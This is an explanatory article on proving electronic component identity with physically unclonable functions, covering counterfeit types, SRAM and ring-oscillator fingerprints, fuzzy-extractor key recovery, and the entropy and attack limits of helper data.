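# Physically unclonable functions and authentication chiplets for proving component identity

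## What it means to prove that a component is genuine

Component authentication means checking that an electronic part is the one its maker produced and shipped. Some methods rely on a secret that the factory writes into the chip. Others use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a physical object or circuit whose response identifies one specimen because it depends on uncontrolled manufacturing differences. Manufacturers can also seal a tiny authentication chip into the package beside the working one. Interest in these methods comes largely from defense buyers and chip designers, because a chip may pass through several companies between the factory and a circuit board, and anyone with the right solvent and a printer can change the markings on its package.

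The buyer at the end of that route usually has only the chip and some paperwork. During the memory shortage of 2026, the Finnish phone maker Jolla stress-tested samples from every delivery to catch suppliers passing off refurbished chips as new, according to IT之家's *存储芯片短缺预计持续至2027年，低端数码设备市场承压* (2026). Such tests measure how a chip behaves, and many counterfeits behave well enough to pass. ERAI, a private organization that collects reports of bad parts, logged 748 of them in 2025. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed it. The true pass rate is probably higher, since companies that file reports often leave out the tests a part passed.

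### What the buyer is trying to catch

*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) sorts counterfeit parts into seven types: recycled, remarked, overproduced, cloned, defective, tampered, and sold with forged documents. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020) adds component replacement, in which an attacker substitutes a different part for the right one. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a crude case, a graphics card with a dummy processor and swapped memory.

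Several of these frauds use real silicon. The US defense procurement rule that I-Connect007 summarizes treats a used part sold as new, or a part with a false grade or date code, as an unauthorized substitution, regardless of who made the die. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that recycled and remarked parts accounted for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents. That figure is old, but it matters here because a recycled chip still has a valid identity, so proving its identity doesn't prove that it is genuine.

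Suppose the maker measured a fingerprint of every chip before shipping it and kept the results. This first trusted measurement of a genuine part is called enrollment. A buyer who later measures the chip and checks the maker's records would see the following.

| Fraud | What arrives | Result of the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip from a discarded board, sold as new | A match, because this is the enrolled chip |
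| Remarked | A chip with a false grade, date or part number on its package | A match with a record that shows the true grade |
| Overproduced | A surplus chip that the contract factory made and sold on the side | No record, unless the factory enrolled its surplus |
| Cloned | A copy of the design from another source | No record |
| Swapped | A different part from the one the maker shipped | No match with the expected record, if the check covers that part |

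The table matches the 2013 assessment by Guin and colleagues, who credited PUFs with detecting remarked, overproduced and cloned parts, but not recycled ones. For recycled parts, they pointed to circuits that record wear. One design compares the speed of an oscillator that slows with use against a reference value, and another writes the hours of operation into memory that a recycler cannot erase. A database could also help by recording that a chip had already gone into a product, but only if the companies in the supply chain kept it up to date.

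Overproduction shows why the record has to identify individual chips. If a designer orders 10,000 chips and the factory makes 11,000 with the same masks, the extra thousand have the same design and come off the same production line. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes recognizing a memory chip's manufacturer and part number from its electrical behavior, but concedes that the method might miss overproduced chips for this reason. A list of 10,000 individual fingerprints would expose the extra chips. But the designer, or someone the designer trusts, has to control the list, because a factory that runs enrollment unsupervised can add another thousand entries.

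### Where an identity can sit

The cheapest way to identify a chip is to store a serial number in its fuses, tiny links that the factory sets once with a laser or an electric current. The number is stable and takes up almost no area, but Guin and colleagues point out that it is easy to clone because anyone can read it and it never changes.

A fused key, a secret key written permanently into a chip at the factory, removes that weakness. The buyer's equipment sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip combines it with the key in a cryptographic calculation, and the result shows that the chip holds the key without disclosing it. A copyist now has to extract the key. Areno lists this as a possible result of reverse engineering, since the key stays in the silicon even when the chip has no power. An insider at the factory could also write weak keys or give several chips the same key.

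Nobody chooses the value of a physical fingerprint. It comes from differences between parts, which may lie in the silicon, for example in the speeds of nominally identical circuits, or in the packaging. Packaging matters because a maker cannot add a circuit to a design that is out of production, and obsolete parts made up 60% of the parts in Akhoundov's figures for 2025. Someone can still mark or photograph the package of an old part if they have a trustworthy specimen. However, a package fingerprint identifies only the package, so how well it shows that the right die is inside depends on how hard the package is to open and reseal.

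A separate authentication chip raises the same difficulty. The best-known example is the SHIELD program's dielet, which is about 0.1 mm on a side. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) specified that the dielet would have no electrical connection to the chip it authenticates.

### Measuring a fingerprint

The use of physical fingerprints in cryptography began in optics, with Ravikanth Pappu's 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT on physical one-way functions, objects that scatter light in patterns that are easy to measure and very hard to reproduce. Silicon versions followed within a few years. According to Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, the early silicon designs showed that small differences in signal delay, left by fabrication, could give each chip its own behavior without any stored secret. The fingerprint could then come from an ordinary circuit made with the rest of the chip,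 instead of a special object read with a laser.

The input to a PUF is called a challenge, the output is called a response, and the two together are a challenge-response pair. In an optical PUF the challenge might be the angle of a beam, while in a chip it is usually a string of bits that selects which circuits to compare. Karimian writes the response as R = P(C, E, A), where C is the challenge, E is the environment (mainly temperature and supply voltage) and A is aging. The function P differs from chip to chip. Since E and A also vary, a chip rarely gives exactly the same response twice to the same challenge, so every check has to allow for some disagreement.

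Take two chips of the same design, A and B, each with a 16-bit response to the same challenge:

| Measurement | Response | Bits that differ from A's enrolled response |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A at enrollment | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | – |
| Chip A a year later | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 2 of 16, or 12.5% |
| Chip B | 0010 1011 0110 1101 | 7 of 16, or 43.75% |

The 12.5% is chip A's error rate, the share of response bits that differ from those recorded at enrollment when the same part is measured again. In practice, this rate is averaged over many repeat measurements. Some papers instead report the share of bits that match, which Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025) call "reliability" in *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)*. Chip A's reliability would be 87.5%.

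The 43.75% measures how much the two chips' responses differ. Uniqueness is the average of this figure over all N(N−1)/2 pairs of N chips given the same challenge. The ideal is 50% rather than 100%, because if two chips always differed in every bit, anyone who knew one response could work out the other by flipping every bit.

The verifier accepts a chip as A if its response differs from A's record by no more than a set number of bits. With a limit of four, the later measurement of A passes and B fails. Sixteen bits are too few to be reliable, though. If an impostor's bits were independent coin flips, about 3.8% of impostors would land within four bits of A's record. And if each of A's own bits flipped independently 12.5% of the time, the genuine chip would fail about 4% of its checks. Moving the limit improves one of these rates but worsens the other, while a longer response improves both.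 At 128 bits, with the limit still at a quarter of the bits, the impostor's chance of passing falls to about one in 150 million, and the genuine chip fails roughly once in 30,000 checks.

These calculations assume independent bits, which real circuits do not guarantee. Karimian stresses that high average uniqueness and a low average error rate do not show whether an attacker could learn to compute the responses.

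How the verifier uses a PUF's responses depends on how many challenges the PUF has. A weak PUF has few, sometimes only one. If the chip sent its response over a wire, an eavesdropper could record it and replay it indefinitely, so the chip keeps the response to itself and derives a secret key from it. This key is used in the same way as a fused key, but the chip does not store it while the power is off. Before deriving the key, the chip must correct any errors in the response, because a cryptographic calculation fails if even one bit of the key is wrong, whereas a comparison with a record can tolerate two wrong bits.

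A strong PUF has so many possible challenges that nobody can record them all, and the verifier sends it challenges directly from outside. At enrollment the maker stores perhaps a few thousand challenge-response pairs and later uses each pair only once, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded response. "Strong" refers to the number of challenges, not to security. Attackers have learned to predict the responses of several strong PUFs from a sample of their pairs, in what is called a modeling attack, and a weak PUF with a well-protected key can be safer.

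### The enrolled part, an unaltered part, the right firmware

A successful check supports the claim that this is the part somebody enrolled. Buyers often also want assurance that nobody has altered the part and that it runs the right firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware), but confirming the part's identity doesn't establish either.

Consider a company that designs a network chip and sends the files to a contract factory. Before production, someone there adds a small circuit that leaks encryption keys when a particular input arrives. Such a malicious change is called a hardware Trojan. The factory makes 10,000 chips from the altered design, and, unsurprisingly, they pass their tests. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes the usual tests of electrical parameters as often ineffective against manipulated parts because they cover too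 little, and Areno considers it statistically impossible in most cases to try every input. The company's own trusted staff then carefully enroll all 10,000 chips. Each altered chip has its own random variations, so uniqueness and error rate both look excellent. A customer who checks one of the chips three years later gets a correct match, because it is the chip that was enrolled, but it has contained the Trojan since before enrollment.

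A fused key would have the same limitation. Areno describes the factory loading keys and other sensitive data after design, fabrication and testing, and an attacker can interfere at any of those stages. Enrolling early still helps because it leaves less time for a swap, and in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?*, a SHIELD program manager advised enrolling parts as early in production as possible. But the silicon must exist before anyone can take its fingerprint, and by then the design is fixed.

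A PUF can, however, be sensitive to changes made after enrollment. Ferens and colleagues describe a design in which a PUF that measures capacitance forms a cage around a circuit, so that drilling through the cage changes the responses. A match from such a device is evidence that nobody has broken in since enrollment, but only for the area the cage encloses. The same review also covers work that disputes the common assumption that any physical intrusion must disturb a PUF. If a fingerprint comes from one memory block in a corner of a large die, there is little reason to expect it to reveal a change on the far side.

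Firmware needs its own check, because an attacker who replaces it in transit leaves the silicon and its fingerprint unchanged. The usual check is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. Typically the chip computes a short digest of its firmware at startup and signs it with a secret key, and the verifier compares the digest with those of approved versions. The chip can store this key in fuses or rebuild it from a weak PUF, so attestation depends on a sound identity. It also depends on the circuits that compute and sign the digest. If the Trojan in the network chip is in those circuits, the chip can run one version of the firmware and sign a statement about another.

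## Reading a fingerprint from SRAM cells and ring oscillators

A chip that rebuilds its signing key from a weak PUF needs a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same on any one chip. Most designs use either static random-access memory (SRAM) or ring oscillators, which both work because no factory can make two transistors exactly alike. SRAM, the fast working memory in almost every processor, fills with a characteristic pattern of ones and zeros when the power comes on. A ring oscillator is a small loop of logic gates that runs slightly faster in some copies than in others.

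### The memory cell at power-up

An SRAM cell holds one bit, usually in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so if the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1. The reverse arrangement is just as stable, so the cell can hold either value for as long as it has power. The other two transistors connect the cell to the rest of the memory for reading and writing.

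The fingerprint appears at power-up, before any software has written to the cell. Van der Leest and Tuyls describe the sequence in *Anti-Counterfeiting with Hardware Intrinsic Security*. With the power off, both inverter outputs are at zero volts. As the supply voltage rises, the upper transistor in each inverter starts to conduct and charges that inverter's output. Both outputs briefly rise together toward a balance point from which the cell could settle into either state. Then one output gets ahead and switches on the lower transistor of the opposite inverter. That transistor drains the lagging output, and the cell locks into a 1 or a 0.

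Which output gets ahead depends mostly on the transistors' threshold voltages, the voltages at which they begin to conduct. Whichever upper transistor conducts first decides the bit, according to *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024), an article from Synopsys, a chip-design company that sells this technology. If one transistor turns on at 400 millivolts and its twin at 420, heat that lowers both by 10 millivolts doesn't change which conducts first. A single threshold voltage would be a poor identifier because it changes with temperature, but the cell responds only to the difference between two of them.

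When that difference is very small, random electrical noise decides the outcome, and the cell may start as 1 one time and 0 the next. Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues (2022), in *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram*, switched a memory of 16,384 cells off and on 1,000 times. About 92% of the cells had a strong tendency toward one value. They also point out that memory designers try to balance the two inverters, because balanced cells store data more dependably, while a fingerprint needs unbalanced cells.

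Holcomb (2007), in *Randomness in Integrated Circuits with Applications in Device Identification*, proposed using the fixed mismatches in a memory for identification and the noise in the same memory to generate random numbers. For identification, though, a designer would rather leave out the noisy cells. A survey by Li and Merchant (2026), *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, describes a quick way to find stable cells. The tester writes 1 to every cell, briefly cuts the power, and keeps the cells that hold 0 once it is restored. A cell that flips despite some leftover charge from the old value must lean strongly toward 0.

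### A real power cut, an early read and an erasure

SRAM produces its fingerprint only when it powers up after losing power completely. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, warn that microcontrollers with ARM processors generally keep their SRAM powered during a system reset, so the memory still holds the last program's data when the processor restarts. A dip in the supply voltage can have the same effect if it triggers a restart without emptying the memory. In either case, the startup code reads old data instead of the fingerprint, and a genuine chip fails its check. The paper suggests ensuring that every reset is a full one, for instance by physically disconnecting the battery.

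Some devices meet this condition without special effort. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes sensors that run on harvested energy and switch off entirely between uses, so each use begins with a fresh reading of the fingerprint. A server that runs for months between power cuts is much less suitable.

The firmware has to read the cells early in startup, before other software uses that memory. Once it has derived the key, it must overwrite the response, or any program that runs later could read the same cells and derive the same key. The memory can then return to ordinary use, although Zeinzinger and colleagues recommend setting aside a separate area where possible. Overwriting also helps counter a form of aging that makes cells less stable.

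### Counting cycles in a ring

A ring oscillator consists of an odd number of inverters in a loop. Because the number is odd, a 1 comes back around as a 0 and a 0 comes back as a 1, so the loop never settles. A full cycle takes two trips around the loop, so if each of n inverters has a delay of d, the frequency is 1/(2nd). *Signal Generator Based Device Security*, a patent application (Suh and Devadas, 2007), describes rings of five inverters that run at about 2 GHz, or about 50 trillionths of a second per inverter. Every ring on the chip has the same design, but small differences in inverter delay make some rings faster than others.

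To get a bit, the chip selects two rings and connects each to a counter. Both counters start from zero and run for the same fixed time. A comparator then outputs 1 if the first counter is higher and 0 otherwise. The choice of rings is the challenge and the resulting bit is the response, as Maiti and Schaumont, in *Improving the Quality of a Physical Unclonable Function Using Configurable Ring Oscillators*, also treat it. (Another delay-based design, the arbiter PUF, sends one signal down two paths and records which copy arrives first.)

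A longer counting window makes it easier to tell which of two rings is faster. *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) gives an example with rings at 2,467 and 2,453 MHz. After a millionth of a second, the counters would stand at about 2,467 and 2,453, and the first ring would clearly be faster. After a hundredth of that time, both would stand at 24 or 25, and the counts could hardly show which ring was faster. A longer window also averages out brief fluctuations in each ring's speed.

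In *A Fair and Comprehensive Large-Scale Analysis of Oscillation-Based PUFs for FPGAs*, Wild, Becker and Güneysu (2017) tested measurement windows from 320 nanoseconds to about 10 milliseconds on 100 identical boards. They chose 1.31 milliseconds because longer windows improved reliability only slightly.

Heat and a low supply voltage slow every ring, so a ring's count is a poor fingerprint on its own. Wild and colleagues used individual bits of the count as the response, and some of them flipped more than 80% of the time when the temperature changed. Comparing two rings removes most of this effect because both slow down together. They don't slow by exactly the same amount, however, so if their frequencies are nearly equal, the faster ring can become the slower one as the chip warms up. In one experiment with five-inverter rings, Suh and Devadas found that pairs more than 2 MHz apart gave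 essentially error-free bits.

### How much information the comparisons contain

Thirty-five rings form 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 pairs, but most of the 595 secret bits produced by comparing the rings in each pair are redundant. If ring A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, so comparing A with C adds no information.

Three rings can finish in six different orders, so comparing all three pairs can produce only six of the eight possible 3-bit strings. That is log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, of information. In general, N rings have N! possible orders, so comparing all the pairs yields at most log2(N!) bits, or about 133 bits for 35 rings. The last column of the table gives the number of bits available if each ring is compared at most once.

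| Rings | Possible pairs | Most information in the order | Bits if each ring is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 1 |
| 16 | 120 | 44 bits | 8 |
| 35 | 595 | 133 bits | 17 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 716 bits | 64 |

Thirty-five is the smallest number of rings whose order could hold enough information for a 128-bit key. That figure assumes the best case, in which every order is equally likely. Even then, a designer can't get all of that information by picking 133 of the 595 pairwise comparisons and treating them as independent, because the result of one comparison can change the odds of another that shares a ring. For example, ring B starts with an even chance of being faster than ring C. If an attacker learns that ring A is faster than B, that chance falls to one in three, because B is now more likely to be a slow ring.

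One solution is to sort the rings and encode the whole order. Wild and colleagues do this in batches of 16, which gives 49 response bits that contain at most 44 bits of information, so the procedure that turns the response into a key has to compress it. Devadas describes a more cautious rule of using each ring only once, which requires 2N rings for N bits. A raw response of 128 bits then takes 256 rings, about seven times the theoretical minimum, but no comparison reveals the result of another.

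### Bias from layout, position and power supply

All of these counts are valid only if chance alone decides which ring is faster or whether a cell powers up as 0 or 1. If the design favors one outcome, the same bit will tend to appear on every chip, and an attacker can learn it by buying a few chips and reading them.

Layout is the most obvious cause. If one ring has a slightly longer wire than another, it will usually be slower on every chip. Devadas therefore requires all the rings to have the same layout, and says this is the only constraint on placement and that even a standard FPGA can meet it. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture.

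Wild and colleagues found the requirement harder to meet than that suggests. The logic blocks on their FPGAs came in several layouts, and even two positions within one block were not equivalent, so they sorted their rings into four types and compared only rings of the same type. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) notes that designers have limited control over placement and routing on FPGAs, which can amplify systematic differences.

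In SRAM, the corresponding risk is a cell whose two halves don't quite mirror each other. To control such variation, Torrens and colleagues drew their transistors with equal widths and in the same direction, and they reported a uniqueness of 49.8%. Some other memories do less well, with the average uniqueness of SRAM startup patterns in Li and Merchant's survey ranging from 42.64% to 51.2%. If 69% of cells leaned toward the same value on every chip, that alone would produce the lowest figure, though the survey doesn't establish the cause.

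Position on the chip affects SRAM cells and ring oscillators differently. Transistor properties can change gradually across a die, but the competing transistors within an SRAM cell are next to each other, so a gradual change should affect both almost equally. Torrens and colleagues mapped the startup tendency of all 16,384 cells and saw no dependence on location. Bijnens and van der Leest also say that a cell's preferred value is independent of its neighbors. Li and Merchant cite work that links a cell's stability to the cells around it. Both could be true, because stability is how often a cell repeats its value, not which value it takes.

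Ring oscillators are larger than SRAM cells and farther apart. On the 100 boards, Wild and colleagues compared rings in rows of 16 and found that bias grew with distance. It was small between adjacent rings, where one ring was faster in about 51% of cases on average, but reached 59% for the worst pair in a row. Suh and Devadas expected the problem to be less serious on custom chips, where the whole array might be 100 to 1,000 times smaller in each dimension than on an FPGA.

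They also proposed a correction for FPGAs. The chip measures the difference in speed between two adjacent rings, does the same for another adjacent pair elsewhere, and outputs a bit according to which difference is larger. A gradual trend in speed across the chip mostly cancels out within each pair. The drawback is that each comparison now uses four rings.

Everything on the chip shares the power supply, which can distort both fingerprints. For SRAM, the speed at which the voltage rises affects whether some cells settle to 0 or 1. A chip that the maker enrolls on a test bench may therefore give a somewhat different pattern on a customer's board where the voltage rises more slowly. One response that Li and Merchant describe is to test the memory under three supply conditions and combine the results to find the stable cells.

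The main danger for rings is other circuits switching at the same time, probably because they lower the voltage in their part of the chip and slow the nearest rings. Wild and colleagues put a block of constantly switching logic in one corner of the FPGA and repeated their measurements. In the worst pair, one ring was faster than the other in about 82% of cases, up from 59%. The test was extreme, since the added block drew so much power that it could shut down a board running from a USB cable. Even so, it shows that a ring design that passes its tests alone needs testing again inside the finished product.

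Average uniqueness fell only slightly with the change, from 22.97 differing bits out of 49 to 22.2, against an ideal of 23.11 for this encoding. Anyone evaluating a ring-oscillator PUF should therefore ask for the bias of individual bits as well as the average uniqueness.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, measured 1,024 bits on one FPGA and divided them into shorter strings to stand in for separate devices. They acknowledge that this does not measure how much real chips differ. In their example, bias and correlation could leave a 10-bit response with only about 8 bits of information, enough for 256 distinct identities instead of 1,024.

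### Choosing between memory and rings

SRAM is attractive mainly because it is already on the chip. The smaller of the two microcontrollers that Zeinzinger and colleagues tested has 96 kilobytes of it, while Synopsys says that about one kilobyte is enough to derive a 256-bit key. A firmware update can add an SRAM PUF to chips a company has already sold, provided the memory starts up uninitialized and the new code runs early enough. On an ordinary chip, ring oscillators have to be part of the design before the chip is made.

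Ring oscillators have the advantage once the device is running, because the chip can measure them whenever it needs a response. A machine that has been on for six months can rebuild its key without restarting. With SRAM, the machine must either cut the power to get a new reading or keep the key in protected storage from startup onward, which gives an attacker more time to try to extract it. A designer could give one block of memory its own power switch, but that means changing the chip and loses the benefit of reusing existing hardware.

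On FPGAs, designers usually choose ring oscillators over SRAM. Most of these chips force their SRAM into a known state at startup, which erases the fingerprint before anyone can read it. *The Butterfly PUF* (Kumar, Guajardo and colleagues, 2008) identified this obstacle, and *PUFBind* (2025) still describes SRAM PUFs as difficult to build on FPGAs for the same reason. A manufacturer can build an SRAM PUF into the device, and Wild and colleagues mention one security-oriented product line that has one. On other FPGAs, the customer can create ring oscillators by configuring the logic, without changing the silicon.

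Those rings can take up a lot of room. The prototype by Lyu and colleagues used 68.1% of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small units that carry out its logic. That figure includes circuits for control and debugging, and the design deliberately gave each of its 1,024 bits two rings and two counters. A smaller design would produce fewer bits and share one pair of counters among all the rings, but it would be slower because it would read the bits one at a time. At 1.31 milliseconds per comparison, reading 128 bits would take about 0.17 seconds, which is acceptable at startup but awkward if the chip has to answer frequent checks.

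Kumar and colleagues' butterfly PUF avoids the wait by imitating an SRAM cell in FPGA logic. It connects two latches, simple one-bit storage circuits, so that each feeds the other. A control signal forces the pair into an unstable state, and when the signal releases it, the pair settles to 1 or 0 almost at once. The designer can repeat this at any time without cutting the power. However, the wiring between the latches has to be very evenly balanced, which Wild and colleagues consider tricky to achieve on an FPGA.

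## Enrolling a chip and rebuilding its key

A chip's fingerprint varies slightly between readings, so the chip uses a fuzzy extractor to turn each noisy, imperfectly random response into the same uniformly random key. The extractor relies on helper data, public data stored at enrollment that lets the chip correct errors in later readings. The most common version, the code-offset construction, needs only an error-correcting code, a hash function and the XOR operation, which compares two bits and outputs 1 if they differ.

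### Enrollment and recovery

At the factory, the tester or the chip measures the response, usually several times, and keeps the most frequent value of each bit. In *Security Analysis of PUF-Based Key Generation and Entity Authentication*, Delvaux (2017) calculates that voting over many readings cuts the later error rate by about 30% compared with enrolling a single reading.

Suppose the response, r, has 1,275 bits. The chip draws 131 random bits, which are the secret it will later recover, and encodes them in two steps. A BCH code, named after the initials of its inventors, expands the 131 bits to 255, with enough redundancy to correct any 18 wrong bits. A repetition code then writes each of the 255 bits five times, which makes 1,275. The result is a codeword, w, one of the 2^131 strings that the code allows. The chip XORs it with the response and stores the result as helper data:

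h = r ⊕ w

At a later startup the chip reads r ⊕ e, where e has a 1 wherever a bit has changed since enrollment. It XORs this reading with the helper data, and the response cancels out:

(r ⊕ e) ⊕ h = w ⊕ e

This leaves the original codeword, with errors in the same places as in the new reading. The chip corrects these errors, recovers the 131 secret bits and hashes them into a key.

In the first step, for example, if five cells give the response 10110 and the codeword repeats a 1 as 11111, the helper data is their XOR, 01001. Later the third cell flips and the chip reads 10010. XORing this with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote restores the 1.

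The helper data for the whole response takes about 160 bytes and can be stored in ordinary flash memory or on a server. Other fuzzy extractors can need far more. One that Zeinzinger and colleagues built using a different construction needed 30 KiB of helper data to tolerate four wrong bits and 1,600 KiB to tolerate eight, which they considered beyond the capabilities of embedded systems.

### From the key to a certificate

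If the chip and its verifier shared the recovered key, the manufacturer would have to guard a database of secrets for as long as the chips were in use. A signing key pair avoids this, because the chip signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes a research processor that hashes its recovered secret to seed such a key pair. The public key leaves the chip at enrollment, and the manufacturer signs it with its own well-known key. The signed public key is the core of the chip's certificate.

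To check a chip, the verifier confirms the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, sends a fresh random number, and checks the chip's signature on that number. The verifier never needs the raw response. The certificate is public, and Microchip's *Anti-Cloning Protection* points out that a cloner could copy it from a genuine device, so the device also has to prove that it holds the private key.

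The same key supports attestation. At each startup, Sanctum's boot code rebuilds the device's private key and uses it to sign a digest of the software it is about to run and a public key for that software to use. It then erases the device's private key and disables the PUF's readout until the next reset.

Some signature schemes can't use the recovered bits directly. An RSA key, for example, has to be built from large prime numbers. A chip can instead use its PUF-derived key to encrypt a private key from another source, and Microchip protects the private keys in its devices with SRAM-PUF encryption. Delvaux notes that this also lets a maker give a replacement device the same key as the broken one. This makes maintenance easier, but a key that can move to another chip no longer identifies one piece of silicon.

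### How often recovery fails

A group of five cells gives the wrong bit if at least three of them have flipped. If each cell flips independently with probability p, the chance of this is

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

When p is 5%, the result is about 0.12%. The BCH code then corrects the remaining errors, but recovery fails if more than 18 of the 255 bits are wrong.

| Error rate of the cells | Error rate after repetition | Average wrong bits out of 255 | Chance that recovery fails |
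|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 12% | 1.4% | 3.7 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 15% | 2.7% | 6.8 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 14.8 | about 1 in 6 |

At a 12% error rate, the chip fails about once in 125 million startups, far less often than the one in a million that Delvaux gives as a typical target, but the same design is useless at 20%. A designer therefore has to choose the code for the worst conditions the chip will meet, and an average error rate measured on a bench is a poor guide to whether that code is adequate.

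The table also assumes that every cell is equally likely to flip. In practice, a chip with unusually many noisy cells will fail more often than the average chip.

Schrijen and van der Leest, in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, designed for an error rate of 21%, just above the worst they had measured across seven types of memory. They repeated each bit 11 times and used three BCH blocks. The design uses 1.03 kB of SRAM to produce a 128-bit key, with a failure rate below one in a billion. Better codes reduce the number of response bits needed. Rübenacke, Cammerer and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions*, used polar codes, a newer family, to protect 312 secret bits. Their BCH design needed 1.75 times as many response bits for the same failure rate of one in a million.

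### What the helper data reveals

The redundancy that corrects errors also reveals information to an attacker. In the five-cell example, the codeword can only be 00000 or 11111, so anyone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the response was either 01001 or 10110. This removes four of the five bits of uncertainty. Over 255 groups, the repetition code reveals 4 × 255 = 1,020 bits. The BCH code reveals another 255 − 131 = 124, for a total of 1,144 bits.

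If the 1,275 response bits are perfectly random, 131 bits of secrecy remain, just enough for a 128-bit key. This relies on an assumption that practical designs usually make, that the final cryptographic hash behaves like an ideal random function and so loses no secrecy. According to Delvaux, the standard proof for a general-purpose family of hash functions would require 384 bits of input secrecy to produce a 128-bit key.

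If each response bit has only 0.95 bits of min-entropy, the whole response has about 1,211. Min-entropy measures how hard the response is for an attacker to guess on the first attempt. The code can still reveal up to 1,144 bits, so only about 67 are guaranteed to stay secret. A 5% shortfall in entropy therefore cuts the guaranteed secrecy roughly in half.

A small bias is enough to cause this. If the bits are independent, cells have 0.95 bits of entropy each when they start as the more common value 51.8% of the time. At about 53.7%, the guarantee falls to zero. In Schrijen and van der Leest's room-temperature tests, five of the seven memory types were within one percentage point of an even split. Another averaged 53.5% ones, which would leave a guarantee of about 7 bits with this code, and the last averaged 42.1% ones, which would leave none.

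An attacker might not know the key even when the guarantee is zero, because the 1,144 bits are an upper limit on the leak. The helper data may partly reveal what the attacker could already guess from the bias. Delvaux worked out tighter limits for several kinds of imperfect response. For independent bits with a 51.8% bias, his method raises the guarantee in this example from 67 bits to about 108. That is still short of 128, and the maker would have to show that the bits are independent.

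### Making up the shortfall

The simplest remedy is to use more cells. Two separate blocks of 1,275 cells, with 0.95 bits of entropy per cell, together guarantee about 134 bits. They need about 320 bytes of SRAM and twice as much decoding as one block. But if each cell has less than about 0.90 bits, the simple limit guarantees no entropy, however many blocks are used.

The designer then needs a different code or a better estimate of the leak. Delvaux searched 490 combinations of BCH and repetition codes for the smallest design that would give a 128-bit key at an error rate of about 10%. With the simple limit, the search found a design with 1,270 cells for unbiased memory and one with 12,750 cells for a 54% bias, but none for 56%. With the tighter limits he proved, 1,530 cells were enough at 54% and 2,295 at 56%.

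Debiasing removes the cells' overall bias toward 0 or 1 before error correction. A method from John von Neumann takes the cells in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the cells are independent and equally biased, 01 and 10 are equally likely however strong the bias is. The basic method yields at most about one bit for every four cells, although later versions recover some of the discarded pairs.

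Another method chooses the secret bits at random and stores pointers to cells whose values match them. Delvaux paired this method with the same BCH(255,131) and five-fold repetition codes. The combination needed 1,785 cells at a 58% bias and 2,040 at 66%, compared with 1,275 for the plain design.

A designer can also reduce errors by selecting stable cells, so that a weaker code, which reveals less, is enough. The energy-harvesting sensors in *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* keep 128 cells out of each block of 1,216 and use a code that corrects a single error. However, about nine cells in ten go unused, and enrollment involves switching each device off and on up to 300 times. The sensors also hash the corrected response to 256 bits and split the result into two keys, but the keys together have at most 128 bits of entropy because they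 come from only 128 cells.

If cells are slightly biased toward 1, selecting the most stable ones also increases that bias. In Delvaux's model of cell noise, keeping only the most stable eighth of the cells raises the bias from 51.8% to about 54.3% and lowers entropy per bit from 0.95 to 0.88. A team that selects stable cells therefore has to measure entropy again on the cells it keeps.

### Attacks on the helper data and the decoder

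The entropy calculation covers an attacker who reads one set of helper data. If the chip enrolls again, it publishes a second set from a slightly different reading. XORing the two sets cancels most of the response and leaves a valid codeword plus the bits that changed between readings. The attacker can correct this like any other noisy codeword and learn which cells flipped. Over many enrollments, this reveals how noisy each cell is. In a biased memory, cells that hold the less common value tend to flip more often, so a cell's noise is a clue to its value. Delvaux used this to refute a common claim that repeated enrollment is harmless. The defense is to allow enrollment only once. Sanctum's boot code checks a one-time fuse first and does not enroll if the fuse is set.

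An attacker may also be able to change the helper data. The software company wolfSSL, which offers an open-source SRAM PUF, says that someone who desolders the flash chip will find only public helper data. That is a fair response to the threat of an attacker reading the flash, but someone who can remove the chip can probably also rewrite its contents.

If a design stores a list of its stable cells, an attacker can replace one cell on the list with a discarded neighbor and then start the device. If the two cells hold the same value, the device recovers the key about as reliably as before. If they differ, the decoder has one more error to correct and recovery fails more often. The attacker can learn almost the entire response by repeating this across the list and observing only whether the device works. Delvaux describes similar attacks on some debiasing methods and on decoders that store an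 error rate for each cell, so several of the remedies for noise and bias also give an attacker more ways to learn the response.

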